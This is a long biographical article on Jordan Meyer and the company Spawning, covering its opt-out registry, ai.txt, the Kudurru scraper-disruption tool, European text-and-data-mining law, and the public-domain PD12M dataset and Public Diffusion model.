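# Jordan Meyer: co-founding Spawning and work on consent for AI training data

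## Meyer's earlier career and the founding of Spawning in 2022

Jordan Meyer builds machine learning software and co-founded Spawning in 2022 with the musician Holly Herndon, the artist Mat Dryhurst and the developer Patrick Hoepner. They started the company to give people a say in whether their work trains AI models, and Meyer became its chief executive. Meyer is associated mainly with two of its projects. Have I Been Trained is a search site that let people look for their pictures in training datasets and register an objection. Public Domain 12M (PD12M), which Meyer, Padgett and colleagues (2024) presented in a paper of the same name, is a collection of 12.4 million images that are in the public domain or whose makers have waived nearly all their rights. Both projects came out of a dispute over training data, meaning the images, text or other media from which an AI model learns.

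### Scraped pictures, opt-out and opt-in

A text-to-image generator turns a written description into a picture. Its developers train it on very large numbers of images paired with text, which they can get from the web because site owners often add short descriptions to images for blind readers and search engines. A program that crawls the web can collect billions of images along with their descriptions. Many of the descriptions are useless ("IMG_0417", or the name of a shop), so developers need a way to filter them out.

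CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in January 2021, made the sorting easy. It has two neural networks. One converts an image into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for text. OpenAI trained the networks to produce similar embeddings for an image and its own caption, and dissimilar ones for mismatched pairs. The similarity of two embeddings serves as a score for how well a caption fits an image.

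The German non-profit LAION ran this kind of filter over a crawl of the web and kept the image-caption pairs that scored above a threshold. The result, LAION-5B, is a public list of about 5.8 billion image addresses with captions. Developers download the pictures from those addresses to train a model. The developers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in August 2022, trained it on parts of the list. The filter measured whether a caption matched a picture, not whether the picture's owner agreed to its use. Removing an address from the list affects what later developers download but does not change existing models.

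Most arguments about permission are about what should happen when an owner has expressed no wish. Under an opt-out rule, developers may train on a work unless its owner objects, while under an opt-in rule they may do so only if its owner has agreed. The two rules give very different results because most owners never do anything. If one owner in a hundred acted, and the pictures were divided evenly among owners, developers could use at least 5.74 billion of LAION-5B's pictures under an opt-out rule and at most 58 million under an opt-in rule. Developers who favour opt-out say that they cannot write to billions of strangers. Artists who favour opt-in answer that a person who has never heard of a dataset has not consented to being in it.

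### WolfBear Studio

Public accounts contain little about Meyer's education or earlier jobs. Meyer's documented career begins in early 2021 with WolfBear Studio, which Meyer ran with Hoepner. A short biography on the digital-art site Raster lists Meyer as a co-founder of WolfBear and describes it as a creative studio making "custom machine learning models with intuitive interfaces" for artists.

The fullest account of the studio's work is Deca's *Glassface's Work with Latent Visions*, an admiring history of one of its clients on a digital art site. It places Meyer and Hoepner in Latent Visions, a chat server with fewer than a hundred members, in spring 2021. Herndon and Dryhurst were also members. A developer known as Advadnoun ran the server and, by Deca's account, was the first to connect CLIP to VQGAN, a network that turns a compact numerical code into a picture.

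The combined program starts from a code, either random or taken from an existing picture, and VQGAN turns it into an image. CLIP scores how well the image matches the user's written prompt, the program changes the code slightly to raise the score, and the cycle repeats until the image resembles the prompt. In *Infinite Images and the latent camera*, Herndon and Dryhurst (2022) recalled an "explosion of experimentation" that began that spring, when a few artists and programmers released free tools of this type.

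WolfBear made such tools usable. Herndon and Dryhurst wanted to animate material from an earlier artwork, and Hoepner wrote software with them to run and control the animations. They sold the first piece in May 2021 as an NFT, a blockchain record of ownership of a digital item. In a comment that Deca reproduces, the writer, evidently one of the two artists, calls these the first AI animations made from text prompts and credits Hoepner for them.

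The client in Deca's title is a musician and video director who works as Glassface. In August 2021, Glassface came to Meyer and Hoepner with a larger idea, which was to use AI to transform all ten thousand CryptoPunks, small pixel portraits that were among the best-known early NFTs. Meyer and Hoepner built a semi-automated process that used each portrait as the starting picture and applied prompts Glassface had written. Glassface picked 4,444 of the results and released them that September as Impermanent Digital.

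A series of chat bots followed. The first, in October 2021, let members of Glassface's chat server type a prompt and see an image within seconds, when most people making this kind of art had to use slow, awkward web pages. A version from January 2022 accepted users' own starting pictures, let them refine a result through several prompts, and could record the finished image on the Ethereum blockchain with one more command. Users had made 500 works with it by March. The last bot specialised in portraits. Over three weeks, more than 50 people produced about 15,000 of them, and voters chose the best 3,333 by comparing them in pairs, using the chess rating system. According to Deca, Midjourney, the company that made such bots popular, opened its own invitation-only test on March 21, 2022, about two months after WolfBear's January bot was in use.

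None of this was work on consent. Impermanent Digital used other people's pictures as raw material, and its model had been trained on what Deca calls "a general image set". For about a year, Meyer had been building products on the kind of training that Spawning would later ask owners about. The experience must have been useful for designing tools for AI developers. It also sets Meyer apart from the many artists who encountered image generators in 2022 as an outside threat.

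### What a model held about Holly Herndon

One WolfBear-era project did touch directly on the question. In October 2021 Herndon released *CLASSIFIED*, a series of self-portraits made by probing CLIP for what it associated with the words "Holly Herndon". The critic Caroline Busta (2021) explained in *Notes on Holly Herndon's debut collection, CLASSIFIED* that the system received classic portraits, abstract images or random noise and had to turn each into a portrait of Herndon.

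In a text for the Whitney Museum's *xhairymutantx*, a later artwork, Herndon and Dryhurst write that they created the technique "with our collaborator Jordan Meyer" and that it later became known as textual inversion. The comment in Deca's history makes the stronger claim that Meyer invented textual inversion "nearly a year before the paper came out".

Researchers published a method under that name in August 2022, and artists soon used it widely. Given a handful of pictures of a person, object or style, the program searches for a new embedding, in effect a made-up word, that makes the image generator reproduce the subject of those pictures when it appears in a prompt. A user can put the word into any sentence. The method does not change the generator itself.

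*CLASSIFIED* came out ten months before the paper, which is consistent with the claim. But the claim rests on the word of Meyer's collaborators, who disagree slightly on whether Meyer invented the technique or helped to, and the Whitney text has no technical description to compare with the published method. It is reasonable to believe that Meyer was searching CLIP's embeddings for a particular person in 2021, but it is harder to say whether the procedure was the same as the one researchers later published.

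The artists drew a less technical lesson from the exercise. Herndon was famous enough for the model to have a distinct concept of her, but that concept consisted mostly of her red hair. Her music and features barely figured in it. In the Whitney text, she and Dryhurst ask, "do we get to choose how we are represented on the AI substrate?" Herndon had not submitted anything to CLIP, and the pictures that shaped its concept of her were already online.

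### The word "spawning"

By then, Herndon and Dryhurst had spent several years working on AI trained under very different conditions. The Fader (2018) reported on "Godmother", a track that Herndon made with the electronic musician Jlin and with Spawn, an AI that Herndon and Dryhurst had built and first shown in Berlin in April 2018. In a statement about the track, Herndon described Spawn as a member of their ensemble and as a child "being raised by listening to and learning from her parents". Herndon, Dryhurst and the programmer Jules LaPlace fed recordings, mostly of Herndon's singing, to a neural network, which produced new sounds from what it had learned. According to the encyclopedia entry *Holly Herndon*, they also trained it on other singers' voices to widen its range. The album *PROTO* followed in 2019.

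The training data for Spawn came largely from the people making the record. The two artists later turned the name into a verb, using "spawning" to mean generating new media from a model trained on existing media.

They might have wanted a separate word because spawning differs from sampling. A musician who samples copies part of someone's recording, and the owner can identify the copied part and ask for payment. A spawned song or picture may contain no copied passage, even when it sounds or looks unmistakably like a particular person. An owner who wants a say therefore has little to point to in the finished work and has to raise the matter earlier, when somebody decides what goes into the training data. Spawning, the company, set out to work at that stage.

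Herndon and Dryhurst had also tried out a form of permission on Herndon herself, called Holly+. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Mat Dryhurst* describes it as "a protocol for shared ownership and licensing" of an artist's identity and intellectual property. Holly+ suited a well-known singer who wanted others to use her voice on agreed terms, but it didn't help illustrators whose pictures were already among the 5.8 billion addresses in LAION-5B.

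### The launch and the company

Spawning launched in September 2022, a few weeks after Stable Diffusion made a capable image generator available to anyone. The founders' first plan, called Source+, would have let artists opt in to AI training as well as out of it. (Source.Plus, the company's later platform for images cleared for AI training, is a separate product.) The first part of the plan that the public saw was Have I Been Trained.

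The founders brought different skills. Hoepner and Meyer knew how to build image software that people without technical training could use, and Meyer had worked on finding out what a model associates with a name. Herndon had a public profile and had found herself represented in a model. Dryhurst had long been interested in the rules under which creative work circulates. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI reports that he calls this "Protocol Art", meaning art that intervenes in systems and protocols instead of producing objects.

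Accounts of who founded the company vary. Metacast's *'Artificial Intelligence?' No, Collective Intelligence*, a page for a podcast interview with Herndon, names Meyer, Hoepner, Herndon and Dryhurst, as does the encyclopedia entry on Herndon. Herndon and Dryhurst's own statement in Villa Albertine's *Holly Herndon and Mathew Dryhurst*, written for a residency in February 2026, credits Meyer but leaves out Hoepner. The Oxford biography of Dryhurst mentions only Dryhurst and Herndon. In an interview with New Suns, Herndon says they "helped start" the organisation. These differences look like ordinary omissions in short biographies of individuals, and nothing in them suggests a dispute over credit. The list of four is the most complete, and the company database Craft gives some further support for including Hoepner, whom it lists as co-founder and chief technology officer.

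There is more agreement about the company's purpose. Herndon and Dryhurst told Villa Albertine that they had wanted "to create a consent layer in AI training", and Spawning's *Announcing Source.Plus* uses nearly the same phrase. The layer is a service between people who publish work and people who train models on it. Owners record their wishes there once, and developers check the record before they train, so nobody has to negotiate over each picture. Using it means accepting that training will continue, which many artists in 2022 did not. It also depends on developers checking the record, and a new company with four founders could not make them do so.

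These explanations come from Herndon, Dryhurst and the company, so they don't establish Meyer's own motives. Herndon had discovered a crude version of herself in a model she had no part in training, while Meyer had come to the subject by building things with such models.

According to the funding database StartupIntros, Spawning announced a $3 million seed round on May 3, 2023, led by the venture capital firm True Ventures. Venture investors expect a return, so Spawning, unlike an artists' campaign, was expected to make a profit. If artists were to register their objections for free, the revenue would probably have to come from AI developers, whose behaviour the company hoped to change.

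It is unclear whether Meyer is still chief executive. In May 2026, Meyer's profile on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, still listed Spawning among Meyer's organisations but gave no job title. The newest dataset on the profile, which judging by its name concerns college basketball forecasts, belonged to Meyer's personal account. The Oxford biography of Dryhurst describes the company's original aim in the past tense, as something that Spawning "attempted to build".

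## The opt-out tools: how they worked and whether they protected artists

At first, Spawning argued that developers could respect artists' objections, even across billions of pictures, if their software could read those objections when it downloaded the pictures. Dryhurst explained the plan to reporters in 2022, and the company later made the technical argument in unsigned posts. Meyer's reported statements from this period are about Kudurru, the most aggressive of the tools.

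### Crawling and downloading

Website owners could already set rules for crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, by putting a file called robots.txt on their sites. Crawlers are supposed to follow these rules, but Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* explains why they do little to stop image training. A web page holds text and the addresses of its pictures, but not the pictures themselves. A crawler saves the page, and whoever compiles a dataset such as LAION-5B extracts the addresses and captions from the saved copy. Later, perhaps years later, a developer downloads the pictures directly from those addresses, using a program that usually never reads robots.txt.

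An owner who edits robots.txt after the crawl is too late. Spawning accepts that a downloader could go back and read the file for every web address, but objects that this would take too much time and computing power. Any program can read robots.txt at any stage, so the obstacles are custom and the resources required.

In May 2023 Spawning proposed ai.txt, a file in much the same format as robots.txt. According to Spawning's *ai.txt*, software would read the file just before downloading a site's media, so owners could change their permissions even for addresses already in a dataset. They could also refuse AI training without disappearing from search engines. To do that with robots.txt, they have to name each AI company's crawler and keep adding new ones, as Spawning's *One Size Does Not Fit All* points out. But ai.txt works only if developers use software that checks for it.

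### From a search to a filtered download

On Have I Been Trained, artists could search the pictures in LAION-5B, for instance by uploading one of their own, and mark the matches that belonged to them. Spawning added the addresses of those matches to its Do Not Train Registry, a database of media that the owners do not want used for training. Spawning later let website owners register a whole domain after confirming their identity by email. It also released a browser extension for registering media on other people's sites.

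Developers could query the registry through Spawning's API, an interface that lets one program request data from another. To make this easier, the company published Data Diligence, a free software package. Spawning's *datadiligence* shows that a developer gives the package a list of web addresses and gets back only those without a recorded objection. After the developer downloads the files, the package can also look for objections in the headers that a server sends with a file, where the art site DeviantArt puts a no-AI notice, and in metadata inside the file. The package ignores robots.txt, on the grounds that its rules are aimed at particular crawlers.

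Suppose an illustrator has a drawing of a heron on her own site, and a fan uploads a copy to a forum. A crawler visits both sites in 2021, so LAION-5B has two rows for the drawing. Neither row records who made the drawing or the page where the crawler found the image's address. When she changes her robots.txt file in 2023, both rows stay in LAION-5B, and a developer who uses the list downloads the drawing twice.

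She then adds an ai.txt file. If the developer's software checks for one, it skips the copy on her site but still takes the forum's copy, because only the forum's owner can add an ai.txt file to the forum. She has to find that copy in Have I Been Trained and register its address separately. If the fan had embedded the picture from her server instead of uploading it, there would be no second copy and her file would be enough. A third copy that appears after LAION compiled its list won't show up in the search. She can register it with the browser extension, but only once she knows where it is.

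Spawning's statements about copies are not quite consistent. When it announced ai.txt, the company promised to automatically opt out "any exact duplicates" of a registered work. In its later post on data scraping, it said there is no effective way to register an objection to an image wherever it appears. Both could be true if the matching covered only identical files in datasets that Spawning had indexed, but then a cropped or resized copy would not be opted out.

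### Eighty million objections and Stability AI's promise

The first large test involved Stability AI. In December 2022 Spawning announced that the company would exclude opted-out pictures from the training data for Stable Diffusion 3. MIT Technology Review's *Artists can now opt out of the next version of Stable Diffusion* (2022) quoted Dryhurst saying that artists had "around a couple of weeks" to object. The deadline eventually fell on March 3, 2023, according to The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data*.

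Spawning then announced that it had collected opt-outs for about 80 million artworks. Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023) reports that a little over 40,000 came through Have I Been Trained, and more than 79 million came through platforms such as ArtStation and large rights holders such as Shutterstock. Individuals using the site thus accounted for about 0.05% of the total. The opt-outs covered about 1.4% of LAION-5B's 5.8 billion addresses, and about 3.5% of the 2.3 billion images that AI as Normal Technology's *Artists can now opt out of generative AI. It's not enough* gives as Stable Diffusion's training set.

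The 80 million figure counts pictures, so it is a poor measure of how many artists objected. The Decoder reports that the partner platforms either let artists opt out or excluded their images by default. Artists on platforms that excluded everything by default in effect had an opt-in rule and were protected without doing anything. That part of the total is evidence of how powerful a default is. The 40,000 figure is better evidence of what happens when individuals have to act for themselves, although the tools for removing an artist's images in bulk were not ready in time, and Spawning checked each claim by hand.

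Stability had described its promise as voluntary from the start. Its chief executive at the time, Emad Mostaque, wrote in a tweet that VentureBeat quoted, "There is no legal reason for this we believe". He said the company was curious about how different datasets would change a model's output. Stability repeated the promise in May 2023 in a statement to the US House of Representatives, *Implications of AI for the Creative Process*.

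Stability appears to have kept its promise. Spawning's *In the EU, Opt-outs Are the Way Forward*, a post from early 2024, states that Stability removed the registry's images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 3 and another model, Stable Cascade. That is good evidence that Stability used the registry, but it comes from a partner with an interest in announcing a success. The post doesn't say how many images Stability removed or whether anyone outside the two companies checked. Removing the registered addresses also wouldn't have removed copies of the same pictures at unregistered addresses.

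### The burden on artists and the case for opt-in

Critics objected first to the work involved. AI as Normal Technology estimated that opting out 100 million images would require $25 million worth of unpaid labour from artists, at one minute per image and $15 an hour. The estimate assumes that artists handle images one at a time, as they did in early 2023. They could later select several images at once and register whole domains, which made opting out much quicker. Dryhurst replied that without a shared registry artists would have to play "whack-a-mole", in VentureBeat's phrase, with every AI company separately. That is a good argument for a single registry, but a registry doesn't help artists who have never heard of it.

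Ed Newton-Rex, who has run opt-out schemes for AI companies, says that even the best schemes "get missed by most people who have the chance to opt out" (quoted in Yavuz, 2024, *Can artists protect their work by suing AI companies?*).

Some critics object to including artists' work by default, so a better opt-out tool would not satisfy them. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, the illustrator Eva Toorenent compared opt-out lists to a burglar's offer: "if you ask nicely, we won't break into your house". When Stability made its promise, another illustrator, Karla Ortiz, told MIT Technology Review that an opt-out means "every single artist in the world is automatically opted in". She wanted the company to destroy its dataset and the models trained on it. In testimony to the US Senate the following July, Ortiz (2023) listed an opt-in law among possible remedies.

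Brookings' *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush* (2025) makes the legal argument that an opt-out rule reverses copyright's normal requirement to get permission first. In it, Mark Nottingham, who has long worked on internet standards, observes that owners formally keep the same rights, but that having to act to use them is "a significant practical shift in power".

Spawning's founders did not defend opt-out as the ideal. Inverse reported that their Source+ plan had included opting in from the start, and by March 2023 the company had released a first opt-in feature. Dryhurst told MIT Technology Review that the opt-out service was meant to supplement legislation or make up for its absence. The case for it was practical, because Stability was about to train a model and no law in force would make it ask every artist first. Registering in time gave artists some say over that round of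 training, which waiting for an opt-in law would not have done. Still, Spawning's registry made it easier for developers to present opt-out as a reasonable settlement, and the critics were right to worry about that.

### Kudurru

Dryhurst conceded to VentureBeat that "technically anyone could scrape the web" and put his hopes for the registry in the few large organisations that trained the most popular models. When AI as Normal Technology wrote about the scheme in 2023, OpenAI, Google and Midjourney offered artists no opt-out.

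Spawning launched Kudurru in October 2023 to deal with developers who scraped without asking. Website owners added it to their sites. It tracked the network addresses scrapers were using and either blocked them or sent back something they had not requested. Michigan Public's *New tools help artists fight AI by directly disrupting the systems* (2023), an NPR report, gives an extended middle finger as one example. Meyer told Communications of the ACM that Kudurru could also send gigabyte-sized files to stall the download, or alter the data to confuse a model.

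Sending the wrong picture exploits the developer's assumption that each address still leads to the picture its caption describes. If a row's caption is "cactus" and the server returns a picture of a platypus, the model trains on a mismatched picture and caption.

Meyer described the purpose more mildly to NPR, saying, "We want artists to be able to communicate differently to the bots". Meyer acknowledged that Kudurru had "unknown attack vectors" and that Spawning would have to adapt as people found ways around it. Gautam Kamath, who studies the robustness of AI models at the University of Waterloo, told NPR that all such defences worked against many things at the time but might not a week later.

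VOA's *Artists Use Tech Weapons Against AI Copycats* reported in late 2023 that more than 1,000 websites had joined Kudurru's network. HOLO's *Mat Dryhurst Resurfaces Prescient Data Defence Network* (2025) quotes Dryhurst's later claim that "We shut down global AI image training for 2 half-hour periods". HOLO's illustration shows Kudurru disrupting img2dataset, a popular program for downloading image datasets, in early tests. It is plausible that Kudurru interrupted that program for an hour in total, but "global AI image training" is an overstatement because developers who had already downloaded their images could carry on training. Like ai.txt, Kudurru also did not protect the heron image on the forum.

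### Fair use and Article 4

The law on whether a developer may ignore an owner's objection differs between the United States and the European Union. Stability's statement to the House sets out the developers' argument under American law. According to Stability, an image model learns from pictures and captions what "fur" or "bleak" looks like, then uses that knowledge to make something new, without storing the originals or stitching pieces of them together. Stability concludes that training is a "transformative" use, one that puts existing work to a new purpose, and that fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, protects it. If the argument is right, an owner's objection has no legal force in the United States.

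There was already some evidence against Stability's claim about storage when the company made it. In December 2022, VentureBeat had reported on research that found cases where Stable Diffusion and similar models copied images from their training data. Such cases weaken the claim that models only learn general features, though they don't by themselves settle whether training is fair use.

European law gives an objection more weight. The EU's 2019 copyright directive covers "text and data mining", meaning automated analysis of digital material. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural institutions mine any work they can lawfully access for research, even if the owner objects. Article 4 lets everyone else, including companies, mine lawfully accessible work unless the owner has reserved the right "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". Spawning cited Article 4 in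 response to the criticism that compliance was voluntary. After the founders of Have I Been Trained pointed to the directive, AI as Normal Technology added a note that companies might have to respect opt-outs in Europe.

A German appeal court has since ruled on what counts as machine-readable. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for copying photographs while building LAION-5B, and lost again on appeal in December 2025. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) explains that the Hamburg appeal court found LAION covered by both articles. The site that published the photographs had reserved rights in ordinary prose in its terms and conditions. The court held that this had not been enough in 2021, because a reservation has to let an automated process recognise the content and exclude it. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* lists the case as pending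 at Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

The Hamburg court's reasoning supports Spawning's general approach, since the registry and ai.txt exist so that software can act on an objection. It does not establish that either is a valid reservation of rights. Spawning had claimed that its registry met the requirements of every member state, but the court was not asked to rule on that claim.

In a July 2026 reply to the European Parliament, the European Commission (2026) noted that companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to using crawlers that respect robots.txt. They also commit to following other suitable protocols, but the Commission was still working with interested parties to decide which ones. Robots.txt was the only file the Commission named in its reply, and Spawning had left it out of Data Diligence.

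### What artists and publishers did

Spawning's approach also assumed that owners would use the tools. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on this in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, although they studied robots.txt, not Spawning's registry. They surveyed 203 artists who share work online, recruiting them through professional networks and asking participants to pass the survey on. They found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, 75% of that group said they would be likely to use it.

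Liu and colleagues then examined the websites of 1,182 artists in two American professional associations. More than three-quarters of the sites ran on one of eight hosting services, and only one of those, the paid version of Wix, let users edit robots.txt freely. None of the Wix users had done so. Squarespace offered a single button for refusing AI crawlers, and 49 of the 293 artists on the service (17%) had switched it on.

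Liu and colleagues suggest that the figure is low because most artists did not know about the settings or could not tell what they did. Indifference doesn't explain it, since 83% of the artists surveyed had taken some action against AI. Of those, 71% had used Glaze, a program that subtly alters a picture to make its style harder for a model to imitate. Ben Zhao, one of the paper's co-authors, leads the team that makes Glaze, so artists recruited through professional networks may have been unusually likely to know of it, but many were still clearly willing to go to some trouble.

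Spawning's domain registration avoided one of these problems, because it required an email instead of access to the robots.txt file. But it didn't address artists' lack of awareness, since an artist who hasn't heard of robots.txt, which is about thirty years old, is unlikely to have heard of a start-up's registry.

AI crawlers respected robots.txt more often than artists expected. Among the artists who had just learned about the file, 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it. Liu and colleagues set up two test websites that used robots.txt to disallow AI crawlers and monitored them for six months. Seven of the nine AI crawlers that visited complied, including those that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta use to collect training data. ByteDance's crawler read the file but did not follow it. Of the 23 tools tested that outside developers had built to fetch pages for chatbot users, 20 never requested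 the file. As Dryhurst had predicted, large companies often honour a signal that they are not forced to follow. But the test used the older robots.txt file and measured crawling, not the later downloading that Spawning wanted to control.

Very few website owners seem to have adopted the new file. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, checked 502 publishers' sites, and its */ai.txt* reports the file at four of them (0.8%): the Danish newspapers Politiken and Ekstra Bladet, the Rio Times and Benin Web TV. By comparison, IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* shows that 38.1% of publishers use robots.txt to block OpenAI's training crawler and 41.3% use it to block Common Crawl, the public web archive from which dataset compilers extract picture addresses.

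News publishers have technical staff and strong commercial reasons to object, and about half of them blocked at least one AI crawler. They used robots.txt, which the large crawlers already read, even though it cannot remove a picture from a list that someone has already compiled. ai.txt may be more common on illustrators' portfolio sites.

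## The turn to opt-in: Source.Plus, Public Domain 12M and the company since 2024

In a June 2024 interview with TechCrunch, Meyer set out a second position, arguing that developers use the easiest data they can get, so the way to change what they do is to give them good data with the rights already settled. The opt-out tools had made developers' work harder, because those who respected the registry had to install extra software and run a check, and ended up with fewer images. Source.Plus, which Meyer was introducing as a universal "opt-in" platform, let developers search for images, filter them and download them in bulk.

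Spawning kept its older tools alongside Source.Plus. In its launch announcement, the company said rights holders had little control over their work and few ways to earn money from its use in AI. It had built the registry to give them more control and hoped Source.Plus would help with both problems. But the new platform did nothing for illustrators whose drawings were already in LAION-5B. Developers who wanted billions of images could still scrape them, and Source.Plus opened with nearly 40 million, less than 1% of LAION-5B's total. Meyer's argument therefore applies only to developers who can manage with far fewer images.

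"Opt-in" was also an odd word for what the platform first offered, which was public-domain and CC0 images from libraries and museums. Developers could lawfully train on these images, but few of the people who made them had been asked about AI. Once the copyright in a painting has expired, no owner is left to agree or refuse. A photographer who chose CC0 agreed to almost any use, but perhaps years before image generators existed. Meyer's word fitted the part of the plan that Spawning had yet to build, a market for living artists' work.

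### A tenth of a cent per download

Spawning promised "premium collections" within months, with artists choosing their own prices and licence terms. Under the plan reported that June, artists would charge per download and Spawning would take a tenth of a cent.

If an illustrator offers 200 drawings at five cents each and 50 developers download the whole set, the 10,000 downloads bring in $500. Spawning's fixed fee of a tenth of a cent per download comes to $10, and the illustrator keeps $490. A platform that charged a 30% commission would take $150 and leave $350. The fixed fee takes a larger share at very low prices, reaching 20% on a drawing priced at half a cent.

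The plan was good for artists, but it is hard to see how it would have supported a company with venture investors. Spawning would have needed three billion paid downloads to take in $3 million, the amount it had raised in its seed round. The paid collections would also have competed with 40 million free images on the same site, so artists would have had to offer something the public domain lacked.

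Spawning also wanted to donate to museums and libraries when developers downloaded works they had published, and said it would outline a plan depending on how the early test went. In the meantime, it saved them money by hosting the images itself. By contrast, each developer who uses LAION-5B downloads the images again from the original sites, whose owners pay for the traffic. Hosting also keeps a collection intact when a museum redesigns its website. Spawning could host the images because they were free to copy. Spawning's *Responsible Dataset Creation and Governance* points out that hosting copies of copyrighted images in the same way would infringe copyright.

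### Selecting 12.4 million images

Spawning used Source.Plus to build PD12M, which it released in October 2024. Meyer and colleagues made it the same size as CC12M, an older dataset of captioned web images, and made a smaller version, PD3M, the same size as CC3M. This put Meyer's argument about easy data into practice, because researchers who had already built training routines around the older datasets could switch to the new ones with little effort.

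They also had a reason to want CC3M replaced. Hugging Face had checked a sample of the dataset's addresses against the Do Not Train Registry and found that owners had opted out 25.4% of them. An old dataset can therefore include many images that their owners now don't want used for training. The makers of CC3M couldn't have consulted the registry, because they published the dataset in 2018, four years before the registry existed. The percentage also counts addresses rather than owners, so a few large picture agencies could account for much of it.

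Meyer and colleagues collected 23.1 million images from museums, libraries, archives and sites that aggregate their collections, 11.3 million from Wikimedia Commons and 3.2 million from iNaturalist, where people post photographs of wildlife. They read the licence information first and downloaded only images that the source had marked as public domain or CC0. They left out other Creative Commons licences, many of which require credit to the photographer, because it is unclear how an image generator could give that credit. On Wikimedia, where anyone can upload, they also checked users' tags for signs of other restrictions and waited two weeks before downloading to give volunteer moderators time to catch bad uploads.

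They then checked the addresses against the registry, which by then covered about two billion, and found no matches. This evidence is limited, because a check by address would probably miss a drawing that someone other than its owner had uploaded to Wikimedia with a false CC0 label.

Meyer and colleagues then cut the collection from 38 million images to 12.4 million. A model trained to recognise scanned pages of text identified 8.7 million of them. The team dropped images less than 256 pixels wide or high, and used a classifier and manual searches to find pornography and racist material. Those searches flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images, or at most 19,000, which the team attributes to starting from moderated collections.

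To find duplicates, they used a network that gives similar embeddings to copies of the same picture, even if cropped or resized. They linked any two images whose embeddings were close enough and treated each linked cluster as one picture. From each cluster they kept a museum's copy if there was one, and otherwise the largest copy. They then used a model trained on people's ratings to score how attractive each image was, and discarded the bottom half. Spawning's *The Making of PD12M* says that this model reflects modern taste and tended to give lower scores to museum photographs with rulers or labels in the frame.

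### Machine-written captions

Meyer and colleagues had Florence-2, a captioning model, write new captions for about 29 million images instead of using the original descriptions. This took eight powerful processors about 18 days. One reason was privacy, since original descriptions can contain personal details that a model may memorise. The other was what they call "style leakage". If a caption attaches a living artist's name to an old painting that resembles the artist's work, a model trained on it will respond to that name as though it had been trained on the artist's own work. They therefore removed from the captions the names of any artists on a Midjourney list who had been alive after 1954, a cutoff that reflects the common copyright term of 70 years after the artist's death.

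A caption written from the picture alone can be vague. One iNaturalist photograph in the Hugging Face preview is captioned "a small bird standing on top of a dirt field", although people use iNaturalist largely to record species. Another caption correctly identifies a magpie. Meyer and colleagues expect better captions once the captioning model also receives information from the source.

They acknowledge a larger problem. The pictures in PD12M may all be free to use, but Florence-2, which wrote their captions, was itself trained on copyrighted material. They wanted to replace the captions with ones from a model trained only on public-domain work, but knew of no such model. CLIP, which they used to sort the images, had also learned from pictures on the open web. PD12M reduced, but did not eliminate, the unlicensed work that went into making an image generator.

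### Mislabelled, Western and old

The launch announcement described the data on Source.Plus as "free from copyright infringement", but in the paper Meyer and colleagues say they cannot guarantee the status of any individual work. They advise organisations to verify the licences in their own jurisdiction. They reviewed just over 0.1% of the dataset by hand, concentrating on difficult cases, but do not estimate how many labels are wrong.

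To correct mistakes, Source.Plus lets any user flag an image for any reason and explain why. The platform hides the image immediately, and Spawning reviews it, then either restores it or replaces it with a similar one from roughly 25 million spare images. These replacements preserve the dataset's overall character, because researchers need a stable dataset to compare models fairly. Each item has its own log of changes. In *Source.plus*, Open Future judged that the platform's real value lay partly in this kind of curation and governance, but it was not a neutral judge because it had proposed many of the same mechanisms itself.

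Spawning called the system community-driven, but users could only report images, and its staff made the decisions. Replacing an image also does not change copies that developers have already downloaded.

Flagging does less to correct the dataset's other main weakness, its skew towards Western and older work. Western institutions have digitised far more of their collections than others have, and work in the public domain is mostly old. Meyer and colleagues accept both points and expect that offensive images remain. Flagging can remove those images one by one, but it can't add missing ones, and replacing each removed image with a similar one preserves the imbalance. Spawning also asked for suggestions of more varied sources and, in a post a week after the release, invited people to upload their own work under CC0. Those uploads could help fill the gaps, but only if people gave their work away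 in large numbers.

Funding was another weakness. Google provided computing credits for most of the captioning and other processing, and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, hosts the images and captions, about 30 terabytes in total, under a sponsorship programme. Both companies develop AI models. Spawning had used venture capital and donated computing to produce a public resource, and had not yet shown that it could pay for one from its own revenue.

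### Public Diffusion

Meyer and colleagues wrote that PD12M was large enough to train a foundation model, meaning a general model that others can adapt, but they did not report training one. The best published evidence on whether such training could work came from a larger collection of Creative Commons pictures. Gokaslan (2024) reported in *CommonCanvas* that the largest image generator trained on it produced results competitive with Stable Diffusion 2. That collection had about 70 million images, nearly six times as many as PD12M, and included images under licences that Spawning had ruled out.

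Spawning's own test was to be Public Diffusion, an image generator trained only on public-domain and CC0 pictures. Meyer was building it with Nick Padgett, by then chief technology officer, although Craft lists Hoepner in that post. The two discussed it in Spawning's *A Fireside Chat with the Creators of Public Diffusion*, an interview that seems to date from late 2024. Padgett said the model had been the idea "since the inception of the company", and that Spawning had first needed to build ways of handling consent and curating data. This makes the opt-out tools sound like preparation for the model, but Dryhurst had not presented them that way in 2022. Padgett was not one of the four founders, and may have made the company's history sound more planned than it was.

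The interview also contains Meyer's clearest statement of a personal motive. Meyer did not want to use a model commercially if its pictures would compete with those of people whose work had trained it against their wishes. These people were in Meyer's own former trades, as Meyer had studied music and later photojournalism at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, worked as a musician and trained with a photographer. There was also a practical argument. Meyer said art schools reported that most of their students wanted nothing to do with generative AI, while about a fifth asked to learn it because they expected to need it at work. A model with clean training data might be acceptable to both groups.

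Meyer acknowledged that the model had no chance of learning what a corgi was, because the team had found "something like 10 corgis" in the dataset. Meyer cited research suggesting that a model needs about 600 images to learn a concept fully, and said this limitation took up most of the time. Image quality worried Meyer less. Meyer said the partly trained model already made detailed photographs and paintings, and had learned camera settings well enough to apply an aperture value to a painted landscape. The company chose the examples published with the interview, and the interview included no systematic comparison with other models.

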